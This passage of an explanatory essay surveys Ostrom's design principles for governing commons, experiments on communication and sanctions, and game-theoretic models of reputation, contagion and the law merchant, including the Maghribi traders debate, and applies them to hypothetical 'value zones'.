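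The fourth principle is that the users, or people answerable to them, should do the monitoring. In the Nepali forest of Jyalachitti, households hired two guards, paid them from their own contributions and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, another forest in Nepal, the local authorities paid the guards and the users had no oversight of them. By the end of the study, people there were taking too much timber. Some arrangements need no guards. In one Peruvian irrigation system, neighbouring fields take water one after another in a fixed order, so the next farmer in line is usually there watching.

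Ostrom found the fifth principle, graduated sanctions, the most puzzling. Under this principle, penalties start small and rise with the repetition and gravity of the offence. Economists who study crime had taught that the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. If an offence is worth 100 and offenders are caught one time in ten, the fine should be more than 1,000. A small first penalty makes more sense if some offences are mistakes or acts of desperation. It shows the offender that people noticed and shows everyone else that the rule still holds, without driving away someone who meant to cooperate. It is a remedy for the feuds that a single error can start between two players of tit for tat.

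In a Nepali village in the 1990s, Ostrom saw a cow grazing in an enclosure that her colleagues called a "cow jail". If a farmer ignored a verbal warning about his water or maintenance duties, three adult members of the irrigation system could together seize one of his cows. Until he paid a modest fee, the council gave out the milk and everyone in the village could see whose cow it was.

Mula, in south-eastern Spain, kept records of trials of farmers who broke its irrigation rules between 1851 and 1948. The Economic History Society's *Water Theft As Social Insurance* summarises a study of these trials and its argument that a community can be better off if it tolerates some theft. A farmer whose crop is dying may gain more from a little stolen water than his neighbours lose. A light first penalty lets him take it, while heavier penalties for repeat offenders keep theft from becoming a habit.

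The sixth principle calls for quick, cheap, local ways to settle disputes. It addresses Telser's worry about parties who judge violations for themselves, because when a disagreement drags on, each side sees it as cheating by the other.

The seventh principle is that outside governments at least tolerate the users' right to make their own rules. Otherwise, a member who loses a vote can ask officials to overturn the result. Groups without recognition have lasted, but they had to make nearly every change unanimously. The eighth principle is that large resources need several layers of organisation, with small groups inside larger ones.

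### Talk and punishment in the laboratory

Field cases differ in too many ways for researchers to isolate the effect of any one feature. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, therefore built a small commons in the laboratory. Their title refers to Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. Eight subjects each divided a supply of tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a common pool, where the return per token fell as the group put in more.

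If X is the total number of tokens in the pool, the group's gain over the safe investment is proportional to X(72 − X), which is largest at X = 36. A subject who puts in x tokens gains an amount proportional to x(72 − X). If the other seven put in 8 each, this is x(16 − x), which is largest at x = 8. The equilibrium is therefore 8 tokens each, or 64 in all, and the group earns about 40 per cent of the possible gain. Restraint is hard to sustain because it makes cheating more attractive. If the others held to their share of the optimum, 4.5 tokens each, a subject with enough tokens could gain two and a half times as much by putting in 20 instead.

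When subjects could not communicate, they put in even more than the equilibrium predicts and earned less. The experimenters changed the conditions after ten rounds.

- **Communication alone.** Subjects met face to face, then returned to their terminals and decided in private. Nothing bound them to their promises, so standard theory predicts no change. In fact their joint earnings rose greatly. They kept their word in many rounds, and when the group total came out too high they scolded the unknown offender.
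- **Sanctions alone.** Subjects could pay a fee to fine someone else. In theory nobody would pay, but they fined each other often. Gross earnings went up, but fees and fines more than used up the improvement. Some of the fines fell on people who had taken little, apparently as revenge for earlier fines.
- **Both.** Subjects could talk and then decide whether to adopt a system of fines. The groups that adopted one earned 90 per cent of the maximum after deducting the fines, because they rarely had to impose any.

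The last result is the best of the series, but the groups chose whether to have fines, and those that did may have been more cooperative to begin with. In later experiments, most of the benefit came from communication. Ostrom took part in one in which subjects steered figures around a screen to collect tokens, and communication helped more than penalties, according to the press account, *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010). *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* describes another test, in which fines by fellow subjects raised neither cooperation nor yields, whether or not the subjects could also make informal agreements. The agreements were much more effective.

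Rules imposed from outside can also work less well than letting users talk to each other. Juan-Camilo Cárdenas and colleagues ran a similar game with forest users in ten Colombian villages. In five villages, people could talk between rounds. In the other five, the experimenters limited each person's harvest to the level that was best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection each round. The villagers under the rule took more from the forest than those who could talk.

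Guala (2010) argues that the ethnographic and historical record offers little support for the taste for costly punishment that subjects show in laboratories. He argues that lasting institutions make punishment require little sacrifice from those who punish, or turn an encounter with a known end into one that can continue indefinitely. Törbel fits this description, since counting the cows is necessary anyway and the official earns money from the fines.

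### Nepal, and a test across 77 cases

Farmers built and run some of Nepal's irrigation systems, and a government agency built and runs others. In 1998, the political scientist Wai Fung Lam compared the two kinds on their physical condition, the water that reached farmers at the far end, and the size of the harvest. After he allowed for environmental differences, the farmer-run systems did better on all three. A later data set of 229 systems gave the same result.

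Part of the reason may be that the farmers need each other. Those nearest the intake can take water first, but a dam of stones and brushwood has to be rebuilt often, and they need labour from farmers further down the canal to do it. Ostrom and the economist Roy Gardner argued in 1993 that this need gives the farmers near the intake a reason to leave water for the others. A permanent concrete dam removes the need for that labour, so the farmers at the far end lose their bargaining power.

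The broadest test of the principles themselves is by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*. They read 91 studies and coded 77 cases from them as successes or failures. For each case, they recorded whether each principle was present, absent or not mentioned. The table shows how many cases had each principle, out of those with enough information.

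| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1. Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Users can change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| 4. Monitors are present | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
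| 4. Monitors are users or answerable to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Quick local dispute resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Right to organise recognised | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

Every principle was more common among the successes. The contrast is greatest for proportional benefits and for monitors who answer to the users, and weakest for outside recognition and nested layers, which most of the failures also had. The contrast is moderate for graduated sanctions, the best known of the principles, which 4 of the 17 successes lacked. Some critics hold that a close community does not need them, and the anthropologist Frances Cleaver described Zimbabwean villagers who preferred spending time negotiating a consensus over water to penalising anyone.

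These are correlations, and in some cases the causation may run in the opposite direction. A study of 95 community forests in the Indian Himalaya found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hire guards once a forest is in trouble. The missing entries may also skew the correlations, if researchers tend to mention a rule when it seems to explain the outcome. Cox and his co-authors were colleagues of Ostrom's at Indiana University, though they tried to limit bias by relying on each study's conclusions rather than their own impressions.

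### How far the cases are from life without a sovereign

Nearly all of these groups lived inside a state, and some were less independent than Ostrom believed. Her cases included the irrigation communities around Valencia in eastern Spain, which she believed had changed little in the thousand years or so since their canals were built under Muslim rule. *Not only peasants* (2017) disputes nearly all of this. The Christian conquest of the thirteenth century broke the continuity, and the king then granted the canals by charter. High-ranking landowners helped run them. In the community of Favara, all three deputies appointed in 1493 were knights and lords of nearby villages, and by 1597 the kingdom's governor had to endorse its regulations. The 1435 meeting that Ostrom treated as pivotal was a routine one whose minutes happened to survive.

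Törbel is a better example of self-government, but even there the village, the canton and the federation accept the users' authority and enforce the general law. The state would stop a villager who resented a fine from bringing armed relatives to the official's house. Users also turn to the courts. The irrigation communities of northern New Mexico still share water under settlements that territorial courts reached more than a century ago. Three of the successes in the table had no outside recognition, which suggests that a group can do without it, but three cases are very few, and a group without a government's approval may still live under a government.

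A second doubt concerns unrecorded failures. Groups that tried to organise and gave up within a year leave few documents, and a researcher looking for long-lived institutions will not find them. Ostrom did not study only successes; she compared them with failures, and Cox and colleagues had nearly as many failures as successes for some principles. But these comparisons do not show what share of all groups facing such a problem solve it, which would be the most useful number here. Ostrom herself concluded only that some users manage it and others do not.

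The third objection matters most for value zones. The political scientists Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor argued that Ostrom's successful groups were each a "community of mutually vulnerable actors", and that this was why they could follow the principles at all. The members met constantly, none could ignore the rest, and each needed the resource to live. Cooperation tends to weaken when these conditions do. In a study of 48 irrigation communities in south India, the economist Pranab Bardhan found less cooperation where farmers had closer ties to towns and markets, which offer other ways to earn a living. Where a few members are much stronger than the rest, they often take most of the benefits and leave the burdens to others. Cox and colleagues accepted that the principles are incomplete in this respect, and had no data on systems much larger than a community.

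### Layers above the village

The usual proposal for larger resources is to nest institutions in layers. A canal system may have one set of rules for dividing water among its main branches and another for the farmers along each branch. Each task goes to the lowest layer that can do it well, and higher layers handle only problems that spill beyond it. Overgrazing was rare on Swiss pastures, but some of the reported cases occurred where several villages shared an alp with no higher layer of common rules. Neighbouring groups can also be linked horizontally, with no authority over both.

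Ostrom extended the idea to the climate in *Nested Externalities and Polycentric Institutions*. She thought cities, regions and nations did not have to wait for a global solution before they acted, because many ways of cutting emissions also bring local benefits such as cleaner air and lower fuel bills, and because small experiments build trust and show what works. She acknowledged that factories could move to places without limits and that some governments would leave the work to others. Much of what she hoped for has happened. A group of north-eastern American states has capped emissions from power stations since 2009, California has run its own carbon market since 2013, and thousands of cities have made pledges. But these efforts have not limited total emissions, and worldwide emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels were higher in 2024 than in 2009.

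Near-Earth orbit resembles a world of value zones more closely, since a few powerful states do most of the damage and no one can compel them. Fragments of old satellites and rockets travel fast enough to destroy working satellites, which creates more fragments. An operator gets the full benefit of each launch but bears only part of the risk from its debris, as in Hardin's pasture. In 2012, Joan Johnson-Freese and Brian Weeden used Ostrom's principles as a checklist to examine this problem.

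Orbit fails the first principle, because the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars states from claiming any part of space and leaves it open to all. It does fairly well on monitoring, since radar can follow the larger fragments and usually trace them to their source. But there are hardly any sanctions. In 2002 the main space agencies agreed on voluntary guidelines that call for operators to clear satellites from low orbits within 25 years. China destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in 2007 and created more than 3,000 trackable fragments. Russia did the same in 2021 and created about 1,500. Both tests drew little response beyond protests. The United States promised in 2022 to conduct no more such tests, and dozens of countries have since joined it, though not Russia or China. In 2023 an American regulator imposed the first fine for debris, charging an American company 150,000 dollars.

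### Which principles value zones could meet

Value zones could probably draw clear boundaries once any race to claim distant resources was over. A galaxy is easier to assign than a school of fish, and the zones would know who was party to the division. They might also copy Törbel's rule on outsiders and forbid any zone to transfer its region to a newcomer without the others' consent. With so few parties, each could take part in making the rules. But if every zone had a veto, they could change a rule only by unanimous consent, like the unrecognised groups. There would be no higher government to interfere with their right to organise, but also none to restrain the strongest zone.

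Zones could achieve proportional benefits and user monitoring for some purposes. They could each contribute to a common task in proportion to what they gain from it, if they could agree on how to measure gains they value differently. They might see a neighbour building a large fleet, but not what it does to the minds inside its territory. Irrigators can watch each other while they wait for their turn at the canal, but zones would have to post inspectors in each other's regions. The inspectors would have to answer to the zones that sent them but would need the host's permission to stay.

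Distant galaxies cannot resolve disputes quickly and locally unless every zone keeps delegates in one place with the power to settle claims on its behalf. Neighbours could build nested layers of governance by forming leagues to deal with harms that cross their borders. The league of all the leagues would have no force of its own and could offer only a place to talk and a shared record of who had done what.

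Graduated sanctions would suit late deliveries and minor harms, and would keep an honest error from turning into a feud. They cannot deter conquest, because a zone that has seized its neighbour's territory may be too strong for the others to punish.

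## Reputation among traders who rarely meet

The villagers of Törbel could punish a neighbour because they lived beside him. A merchant who buys spoiled pepper from a stranger in a foreign port may never see the seller again, so he can't use tit for tat or the grim trigger to punish him. But the seller will want to trade with another merchant next season, who can punish him instead.

### When the next partner punishes

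*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) shows how patient traders must be for reputation to deter cheating. In its game, traders may change partners every round. Two honest traders earn 1 each, and two who cheat each other earn nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β.

Traders deal honestly with anyone in good standing. Someone who breaks this rule loses good standing. To regain it, he must deal honestly with his next partner while that partner cheats him. Two offenders who meet deal honestly with each other. The penance is the same one that makes reparations credible between two partners, except that the offender serves it with a stranger.

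Consider a trader in good standing who is tempted to cheat. Honesty brings 1 now and 1 in the next round, which is worth 1 + δ. Cheating brings α now and a loss of β in the next round, which is worth α − δβ. From then on, both plans pay the same. Honesty is therefore at least as good if

δ ≥ (α − 1)/(1 + β).

The offender must also be willing to accept the punishment. If he submits, he loses β now and earns 1 in the next round, for a total of δ − β. If he resists by cheating as well, he earns nothing now, stays in bad standing and loses β in the next round, for a total of −δβ. He submits if δ ≥ β/(1 + β). The first theorem in the 1990 paper combines the two conditions. The rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if

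δ ≥ max[β/(1 + β), (α − 1)/(1 + β)].

With α = 2 and β = 1, both fractions equal one half, so δ must be at least 0.5. Raising β to 3 makes cheating less tempting, because the cheat will suffer the same heavy loss from the next partner, and the fraction for temptation falls to 0.25. But it also makes the penance harder to accept, so the other fraction rises to 0.75 and traders need more patience.

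The standard prisoner's dilemma payoffs, put on this scale, give α = 2 and β = 0.5. The threshold is then 2/3, the same as for one round of penance between two permanent partners. Punishment by strangers thus requires no more patience per encounter than punishment by the victim. But δ now depends on how soon a trader will meet anyone who knows his record, rather than the same partner. Suppose he values a payoff next year at 0.9 of the same payoff this year. If he sees a particular partner once in ten years, δ for that relationship is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, which is too low to keep him honest. If he trades with somebody every year, δ is 0.9. Value zones that seldom deal with any one neighbour could gain in the same way, provided there are more than a handful of zones.

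Bystanders in this model have two reasons to punish an offender. The offender has to deal honestly, so a bystander who cheats him earns α instead of 1. A bystander who deals honestly with him breaks the rule and becomes the next target. Only the second reason applies to a boycott, because a merchant who refuses to deal with a cheat gives up a profitable trade. The other merchants must then be ready to punish anyone who ignores the boycott, and they have to find out who did.

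Traders also need to know why someone cheated. Suppose C hears that A cheated D last season. D may have been an offender whom A was supposed to cheat, in which case A did nothing wrong. Milgrom and colleagues therefore note that knowing what each partner did in the last round is not enough. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) showed that a simple label can replace the full history. If every member carries a label, such as reputation, membership or a licence, and it changes by a fixed rule, the community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome, though someone still has to keep the labels accurate.

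Milgrom and colleagues show that honest trade fails when traders have no information about each other. They imagine two endless lines of traders moving past each other in opposite directions. Each trader deals once with everyone he passes, knows nothing about their past, and can never affect anyone he will meet later. Because his future is the same whatever he does now, he takes the larger payoff. Their second theorem states that in every equilibrium of this game, every trader cheats at every opportunity. The rest of their paper restores honest trade by adding a judge who keeps records.

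### Punishment by contagion

In a finite group, the effects of a trader's conduct can come back to him through people he has never met. Kandori used this to show that even traders who cannot recognise each other may be able to cooperate. Everyone starts out honest, but anyone who cheats or is cheated then cheats every later partner. If A cheats B, then B cheats C, C cheats D, and the cheating eventually reaches the people A trades with.

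Cheating spreads quickly. At first nearly every cheat meets an honest partner, who then starts cheating too, so the number of cheats roughly doubles each round. They make up half of a group of 1,000 after about ten rounds and half of a group of a million after about twenty. Wolitzky (2022) points out in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that the patience needed to deter the first offence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

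But victims may not want to pass the cheating on. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, considers the first victim, B, when only A has cheated so far. If B now cheats C, B makes a small gain but starts a second chain of cheating that will reach B sooner. B may do better to absorb the loss and stay honest, and if A foresees this, the threat does not deter A. Kandori's solution requires an honest trader to lose so much when a partner cheats that nobody who has seen cheating risks staying honest. The necessary loss becomes implausibly large as the group grows.

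Contagion is also fragile, because a single act of cheating eventually ends cooperation for everybody. If each trader has a 1 per cent chance of cheating by mistake in any round, the chance that at least one does so in that round is about 10 per cent in a group of 10 and 63 per cent in a group of 100. This would be dangerous for value zones, since one misread event could turn every zone against every other.

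Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, made contagion more robust by adding amnesties. After each round all the traders see the same random number, and if it is high enough they forget every past offence. Amnesties weaken the deterrent, but they also make victims more willing to punish by cheating in turn, because spreading the cheating no longer destroys cooperation for good. Ellison set the chance of an amnesty so that, while nobody else is cheating, a trader neither gains nor loses by starting. Once others have begun to cheat, one more cheat has less effect on later trades, so victims do better to punish. The method works for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs if the traders are patient enough, and it still works if they make independent errors at a low rate.

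Ellison also showed that traders can do without the random number. They can treat rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game and rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, without letting cheating in one game affect how they play the others. The wait between rounds of the same game lowers its discount factor, which softens the punishment much as an amnesty does. Without amnesties, however, errors eventually destroy cooperation.

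Neither version works well when some people always cheat. They restart the contagion after every amnesty, and a trader who has met several of them may decide that honesty is no longer worth trying. In *Observations on Cooperation*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) studied a wider class of traders, those committed to a fixed way of playing, and found that even a small fraction of them destabilises the mechanisms earlier theorists proposed. Cooperation can survive if each trader sees a few of the partner's past actions. Wolitzky likewise argues that realistic community enforcement depends on punishing individuals, which takes a lot of information and communication. If traders see each other's conduct imperfectly and can only punish the whole group at once, cooperation requires the gap between δ and 1 to shrink almost exponentially as the group grows.

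The prisoner's dilemma also makes contagion look easier than it is, because a punisher in that game gains by cheating. But a buyer who has met one dishonest seller gains nothing by refusing to trust the next, who is probably honest. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) proved that large and patient communities can sustain cooperation in such games too. In their scheme, buyers delay punishment until a set date, when each can expect many others to punish too. Merchants seem unlikely to arrive at such a plan on their own.

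Online marketplaces punish individuals on a very large scale. An eBay buyer may deal only once with a seller thousands of miles away and will rarely go to court, but a bad rating drives away other buyers. Wolitzky describes two weaknesses in these systems. First, a cheat can return under a new name, so newcomers have to accept worse terms for a while; otherwise a good record would be worth no more than a fresh one. Second, victims may be afraid to complain. In 2006 and 2007, eBay sellers often rated a buyer just after the buyer rated them, especially when both ratings were bad. In 2008 eBay switched to rating only sellers. A zone that holds a galaxy could hardly return under a new name, but its victims might well be afraid to accuse it.

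### The Maghribi traders

The Maghribi traders are the best-known historical example of multilateral punishment, and one of the most disputed. They were Jewish merchants from Muslim Sicily and Spain and from North Africa west of Egypt, who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Historians know them mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a room attached to a synagogue in Fustat (Old Cairo), where people left discarded writings that might contain the name of God, as well as contracts, accounts and many business letters. The historian Moshe Gil published 818 documents by or about these traders.

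A merchant in Fustat could avoid a long voyage by shipping his goods to an agent in Palermo, but he could not watch the sale. The agent might neglect the goods, disappear with them, or report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

The economic historian Avner Greif proposed that the Maghribis solved this problem through what he called a coalition. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), he described a group whose members hired only each other as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (1993), he supported the idea with a model of the wage that keeps an agent honest.

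Suppose an agent who cheats gets 10 instead of that season's wage, and that δ is 0.9 per season. A fifth of agents lose their posts each season for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as a merchant's bankruptcy. An agent without a post earns nothing and has an even chance of finding one each season, unless merchants shun him. The lowest wages that keep an agent honest are then as follows.

| Who refuses to hire a cheat | Agent with a clean record | Known cheat |
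|---|---|---|
| Only the victim | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Every merchant | 1.2 | 2.8 |

If only the cheated merchant punishes a dishonest agent, the agent soon finds another employer, so merchants must pay a high wage to make the job worth keeping. A wage of 1.2 is enough if every merchant refuses to hire agents who have cheated, because dismissal then ends the agent's career.

In the model, merchants also have a selfish reason to join in. A known cheat who finds a post expects no other merchant to hire him after it ends. He therefore has less to lose than an agent with a clean record, and a merchant must pay him 2.8 a season to keep him honest. Each merchant prefers the cheaper agent, even if he has nothing against the cheat, so nobody needs to punish merchants who hire cheats. But this depends on what merchants expect of each other. If they expect only the victim to refuse to hire the cheat, he costs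 no more than any other agent, and the other merchants have no reason to avoid him.

Both expectations are self-confirming, and Greif uses culture to explain why different groups settled on different ones. He argues that the Maghribis, who shared Jewish and Muslim ideas of collective responsibility, expected everyone to respond to cheating. The merchants of twelfth-century Genoa had a more individualistic culture and relied on the victim's response and on courts.

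### What the letters show

Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) rejected almost all of this in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*. They argued that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work, and that the Maghribis enforced contracts mainly through the courts. Greif (2012) answered a later version of their critique case by case in *The Maghribi traders*.

The most detailed argument is about Abun ben Sadaqa, who wrote from Jerusalem in 1055 to a merchant named Hayyim. People were accusing Abun of taking a Maghribi elder's money, and he complained that Hayyim was ashamed to receive his letters. Greif originally wrote that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abun until he paid compensation. Edwards and Ogilvie printed Hillay Zmora's English translation of the letter and found no mention of Sicilian merchants or compensation. They could identify only one man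 who had stopped answering Abun, Naharay ben Nissim in Fustat, and the two were doing business again within four years. They also took a reference to "the court of the Head" as evidence that the accusers had gone to court.

Greif replied that the word in the original is *majlis*, which means a hall where people gather and is not the usual term for a law court. He also quoted a later letter in which Abun complained that nobody in the region would go into business with him. The Geniza historian Jessica Goldberg, on whom both sides rely, concluded that Abun cleared his name but had little success keeping his associates or finding new ones. This is good evidence that people whom Abun had not harmed avoided him. The claim about Sicily is weaker because it depends on Hayyim having passed the news to his relatives there. Greif does not return to the compensation in his discussion of the case.

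In another case, from around 1040, a merchant in Fustat accused Yahya ben Musa, his agent in Tunisia, of keeping the merchant's money. People who owed money to the estate of Yahya's father then refused to pay. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that they refused only after a power of attorney arrived from Egypt, and that a judge then calmed the dispute. Greif points out that the accuser had already appealed to the court several times without result. The accuser was now threatening to tell Jewish communities "in east and west" what Yahya had done. The two accounts are more compatible than either side allows, because private debtors imposed the penalty after a legal document spread the accusation.

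A third letter is harder to use as evidence. Khalluf ben Musa in Palermo sold a partner's pepper cheaply, later got a better price for his own, and shared the gain with the partner, although he wanted to end the partnership. Greif infers from this that Khalluf was protecting his reputation with other traders. Edwards and Ogilvie think he was trying to make the separation easier. They also quote his remark that he would never have entered the partnership if he had listened to what people said. He had evidently heard bad reports and gone ahead anyway, so such reports did not always lead to a boycott.

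Edwards and Ogilvie also doubt that news travelled fast or accurately enough for a boycott to work. Two brothers in Algeria wrote to a third in Jerusalem a year after he had died. Traders complained of lies told about them, and a merchant who could win compensation by accusing his agent had a reason to lie. Greif answers that news did not have to reach everyone, because a merchant needed only to be able to ask about an agent before hiring him. By one count, about 15 per cent of the letters' content concerned the behaviour of other traders. Greif's answer largely meets the objection about speed, but does little to establish which reports were true.

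### Counting the lawsuits

The claim about courts is easier to check. Edwards and Ogilvie cite Gil's judgement that, with some exceptions, Maghribi business associations rested on a deed drawn up by a court. They also cite traders who sued over debts in Jewish courts, went before Muslim judges, and in some cases had soldiers sent to make a debtor pay. Greif's first rebuttal, *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008), replies that less than 1 per cent of the documents' content concerned legal activity of any kind. It finds evidence of thousands of agency relations, about three quarters of them without a legal contract, but fewer than six court documents that might concern a dispute with an agent.

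In 2012 Greif did another count of Gil's main collection of 745 documents and found at most six court documents about agency disputes, or 0.8 per cent. He also addressed the claim that Maghribis often worked with outsiders. Edwards and Ogilvie's examples total between 6 and 10 Muslim partners and agents, out of at least 550 people. In Genoa, by contrast, outsiders sent or carried at least 18 per cent of the value that went abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164.

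The surviving papers may understate how often traders used Muslim courts. Edwards and Ogilvie argued that records in Arabic script, which those courts required, were less likely to end up in the Geniza. Greif replied that many Arabic documents did end up there, and that Jews at this time still took most civil cases to Jewish courts. Greif also acknowledges a more basic problem with counting lawsuits. There may be few of them because courts are useless or because courts deter cheating so well that nobody needs to sue. A small number of boycotts is just as ambiguous, because merchants seldom have to carry out a boycott when the threat of one prevents cheating.

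Greif therefore puts more weight on what the courts could do. A Jewish court had no means of its own to force an absent agent to appear or to check his account of a distant sale. In one case from 1085, a merchant in Alexandria sued over a partnership formed about ten years earlier, from which he had received neither accounts nor money. He acted only after hearing that his partner was in Fustat. This suggests that courts were a poor remedy against an agent who kept moving, though they may have worked better for debts a merchant could prove with a document.

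### Where the two sides agree

The two positions are now closer than the tone of the dispute suggests. In the version published in the *Economic History Review*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) accept that some of the traders formed a "web of trusted business associates" that helped to enforce contracts, but deny that it was exclusive or had a clear membership. Greif accepts that the Maghribis used courts and sometimes hired outsiders, and says he never described a closed group that acted as one. His original definition, in which members hired only members, was stricter than the position he now defends.

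Scholars still disagree about how much each mechanism mattered, whether the Genoese were really different, and whether culture explains anything. Economists still use the example. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, cite the Maghribis alongside Kandori's and Ellison's models in discussing how groups cooperate. The letters are better evidence that a trader's associates, and some of their associates, became wary of him when they heard of an accusation than that the whole community boycotted him.

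A looser network of this kind can still support a good deal of trust. Wolitzky describes a study of lending in two shantytowns in Lima, where friends in effect vouched for borrowers. The amount a person could borrow through a chain of acquaintances depended largely on the weakest friendship in it, because a borrower who defaulted would lose those friendships. Such a network needs no list of members, but it offers little to a stranger nobody can vouch for.

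In Greif's account, courts also helped make reputation effective. They made misconduct public, helped define what counted as cheating, and recorded settlements. A court could do this even if it could not seize an agent in another port.

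## Judges who cannot compel payment

Milgrom and colleagues modeled a court that keeps records but cannot make anyone pay, basing it loosely on the medieval trade fairs of Champagne in north-eastern France. They added a judge, the "law merchant", to their game between merchants who know nothing of each other's past. The judge's records give merchants who want to go on trading a reason to keep their own record clean.

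Honesty would also return if everyone knew everything about everyone, but spreading that much information is expensive. Under cheaper systems, traders have weak incentives to check their partners or report cheating. A trader who checks a partner's past pays for the check, but much of the benefit goes to others because checking deters cheats. A victim who complains spends more money on a loss that has already happened.

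### One round with a judge

Each round of the model has six steps.

1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether his partner has any unpaid judgments. Both partners learn who asked and what the judge answered.
2. The two trade, with the same payoffs as in the version without a judge: honest partners earn 1 each, and cheating an honest partner earns α.
3. The victim may appeal to the judge at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query in step 1.
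4. The judge, who always discovers the truth, orders the cheat to pay the victim J.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which is at least J and usually more, because some value is lost in the transfer.
6. The judge permanently records any judgment that the cheat has not paid.

Traders pay for a query every round. They deal honestly if both have asked and neither has an unpaid judgment. Otherwise both cheat, which amounts to refusing to trade, so a trader with an unpaid judgment never earns anything again. Milgrom and colleagues proved that this behaviour is an equilibrium if and only if

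(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

The left side is the value of staying in good standing, which brings 1 − Q in every future round. If the judgment cost the cheat more than that, he would refuse to pay and leave the trade, and the victim, foreseeing this, would not appeal. A sovereign who can seize property does not face this upper limit. On the right, α − 1 is the extra profit from cheating. If the judgment cost the cheat less than that, he could pay and still come out ahead. The last term, f(C), keeps the award at least as large as the cost of an appeal, since otherwise victims would not appeal and the judge would never learn of the offence.

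Traders pay for queries because of the rule on appeals. A trader who has not made a query cannot appeal, so his partner, who knows this, cheats him. Each trader pays to protect himself, but his query also helps to deter cheating against everyone else, and the judge earns fees even when there are no disputes.

In the hardest of the paper's three numerical examples, α is 7, a query costs a third of the profit from an honest trade, an appeal costs 3, half of any payment is lost in the transfer, and δ is 0.9. Good standing is then worth about 0.67 × 9, or 6, and the extra profit from cheating is also 6. The victim must receive at least 3 to make an appeal worthwhile, which costs the cheat 6. Only one judgment works, and it takes 6 from the cheat and gives the victim 3. (The paper lists the judgment as 6, which has to mean the cost to the cheat. An award of 6 would cost him 12, and he would not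 pay it.)

In this example, good standing is worth just enough to make the cheat pay. If δ fell to 0.89, it would be worth only 5.4 and he would refuse. The judgment deters cheating but does not compensate the victim, because the 3 he receives only covers the appeal. It would therefore be a poor remedy for damage that a victim could not survive.

As long as everyone expects the system to work, nobody cheats, appeals or pays a judgment. The only running cost is Q, which in this example takes a third of the gains from trade. Milgrom and colleagues suggest that this cost is why states eventually took over enforcement. A ruler who can jail debtors saves traders the cost of checking each other, so state enforcement lowered the cost of honest trade that was already possible. They add that a full comparison would have to include the corruption of state courts.

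The record can be as simple as one of Kandori's labels, since the judge needs to report only whether a trader has an unpaid judgment. In a review, *'The Law Merchant,' by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, Almendares (2025) contrasts this record with a blockchain, a shared ledger that may hold every transaction ever made.

### Paying from far away

Milgrom and colleagues warn that fines will not work if traders live far apart and hold most of their wealth in forms that are hard to transfer, such as land, fixed capital or family connections. If nine tenths of a payment were lost in the transfer instead of half, the cheat in the hardest example would have to give up 30 for the victim to receive 3, and he would do so only if δ were about 0.98 or higher.

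A value zone's wealth consists mostly of stars and whatever it has built around them, which are very hard to transfer. But a zone could also pay by changing something at home. If a zone indifferent to animals owed damages to one that cared about them, it might settle by ending a practice that harmed animals and that it hardly valued. Milgrom and colleagues excluded such bargains by assuming that a payment never costs the payer less than the victim receives. This assumption would sometimes be false between zones with different values. Victims would then have more reason to appeal, but the judge would have to set larger awards, because a payment that costs the cheat little does not deter cheating. The victim would also need a way to confirm that the practice had ended.

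### Judges who extort

Milgrom and colleagues considered a judge who threatens to report an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader pays a bribe. They found an equilibrium in which honest traders refuse. Every trader expects that anyone who pays once will face the same demand in every later round, for as much as α − Q, the most he could earn by cheating. Paying once would therefore lose him his whole future in the trade. If he refuses, he sits out one round and then returns. The judge gets no bribe and loses a fee, so he has no reason to demand a bribe.

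This works even if the traders cannot warn each other about the judge, but they have to be patient enough. A trader who gives in has no future left to protect, so he will also cheat his partner in that round and ignore the judgment. Refusing is better if

α ≤ 1 + (1 − Q)(2δ − 1)/(1 − δ).

In the hardest example, the right side is about 6.4 and α is 7, so the condition fails. A trader facing a small demand would pay it, cheat his partner and leave for good. A δ of about 0.91 would be enough to prevent this.

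Bribes from guilty traders are harder to stop. A trader with an unpaid judgment could pay the judge to hide it, cheat a new partner and ignore the next judgment too. In the same example, the trader would make about 6.7 and could share that with the judge, whose honest income from the two partners is at most 0.7. Milgrom and colleagues thought this was probably the hardest corruption to deter, and did not solve it. A zone planning one enormous fraud could offer a judge more than many years of fees.

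### Whose idea of a wrong?

Everyone in the 1990 model agrees on what cheating is, so the judge only has to find out whether it happened. Groups with different values may not agree on what cheating is. In *What is Law?* (2011), Hadfield and Weingast asked how people can coordinate punishment when each has a private view of what counts as a wrong.

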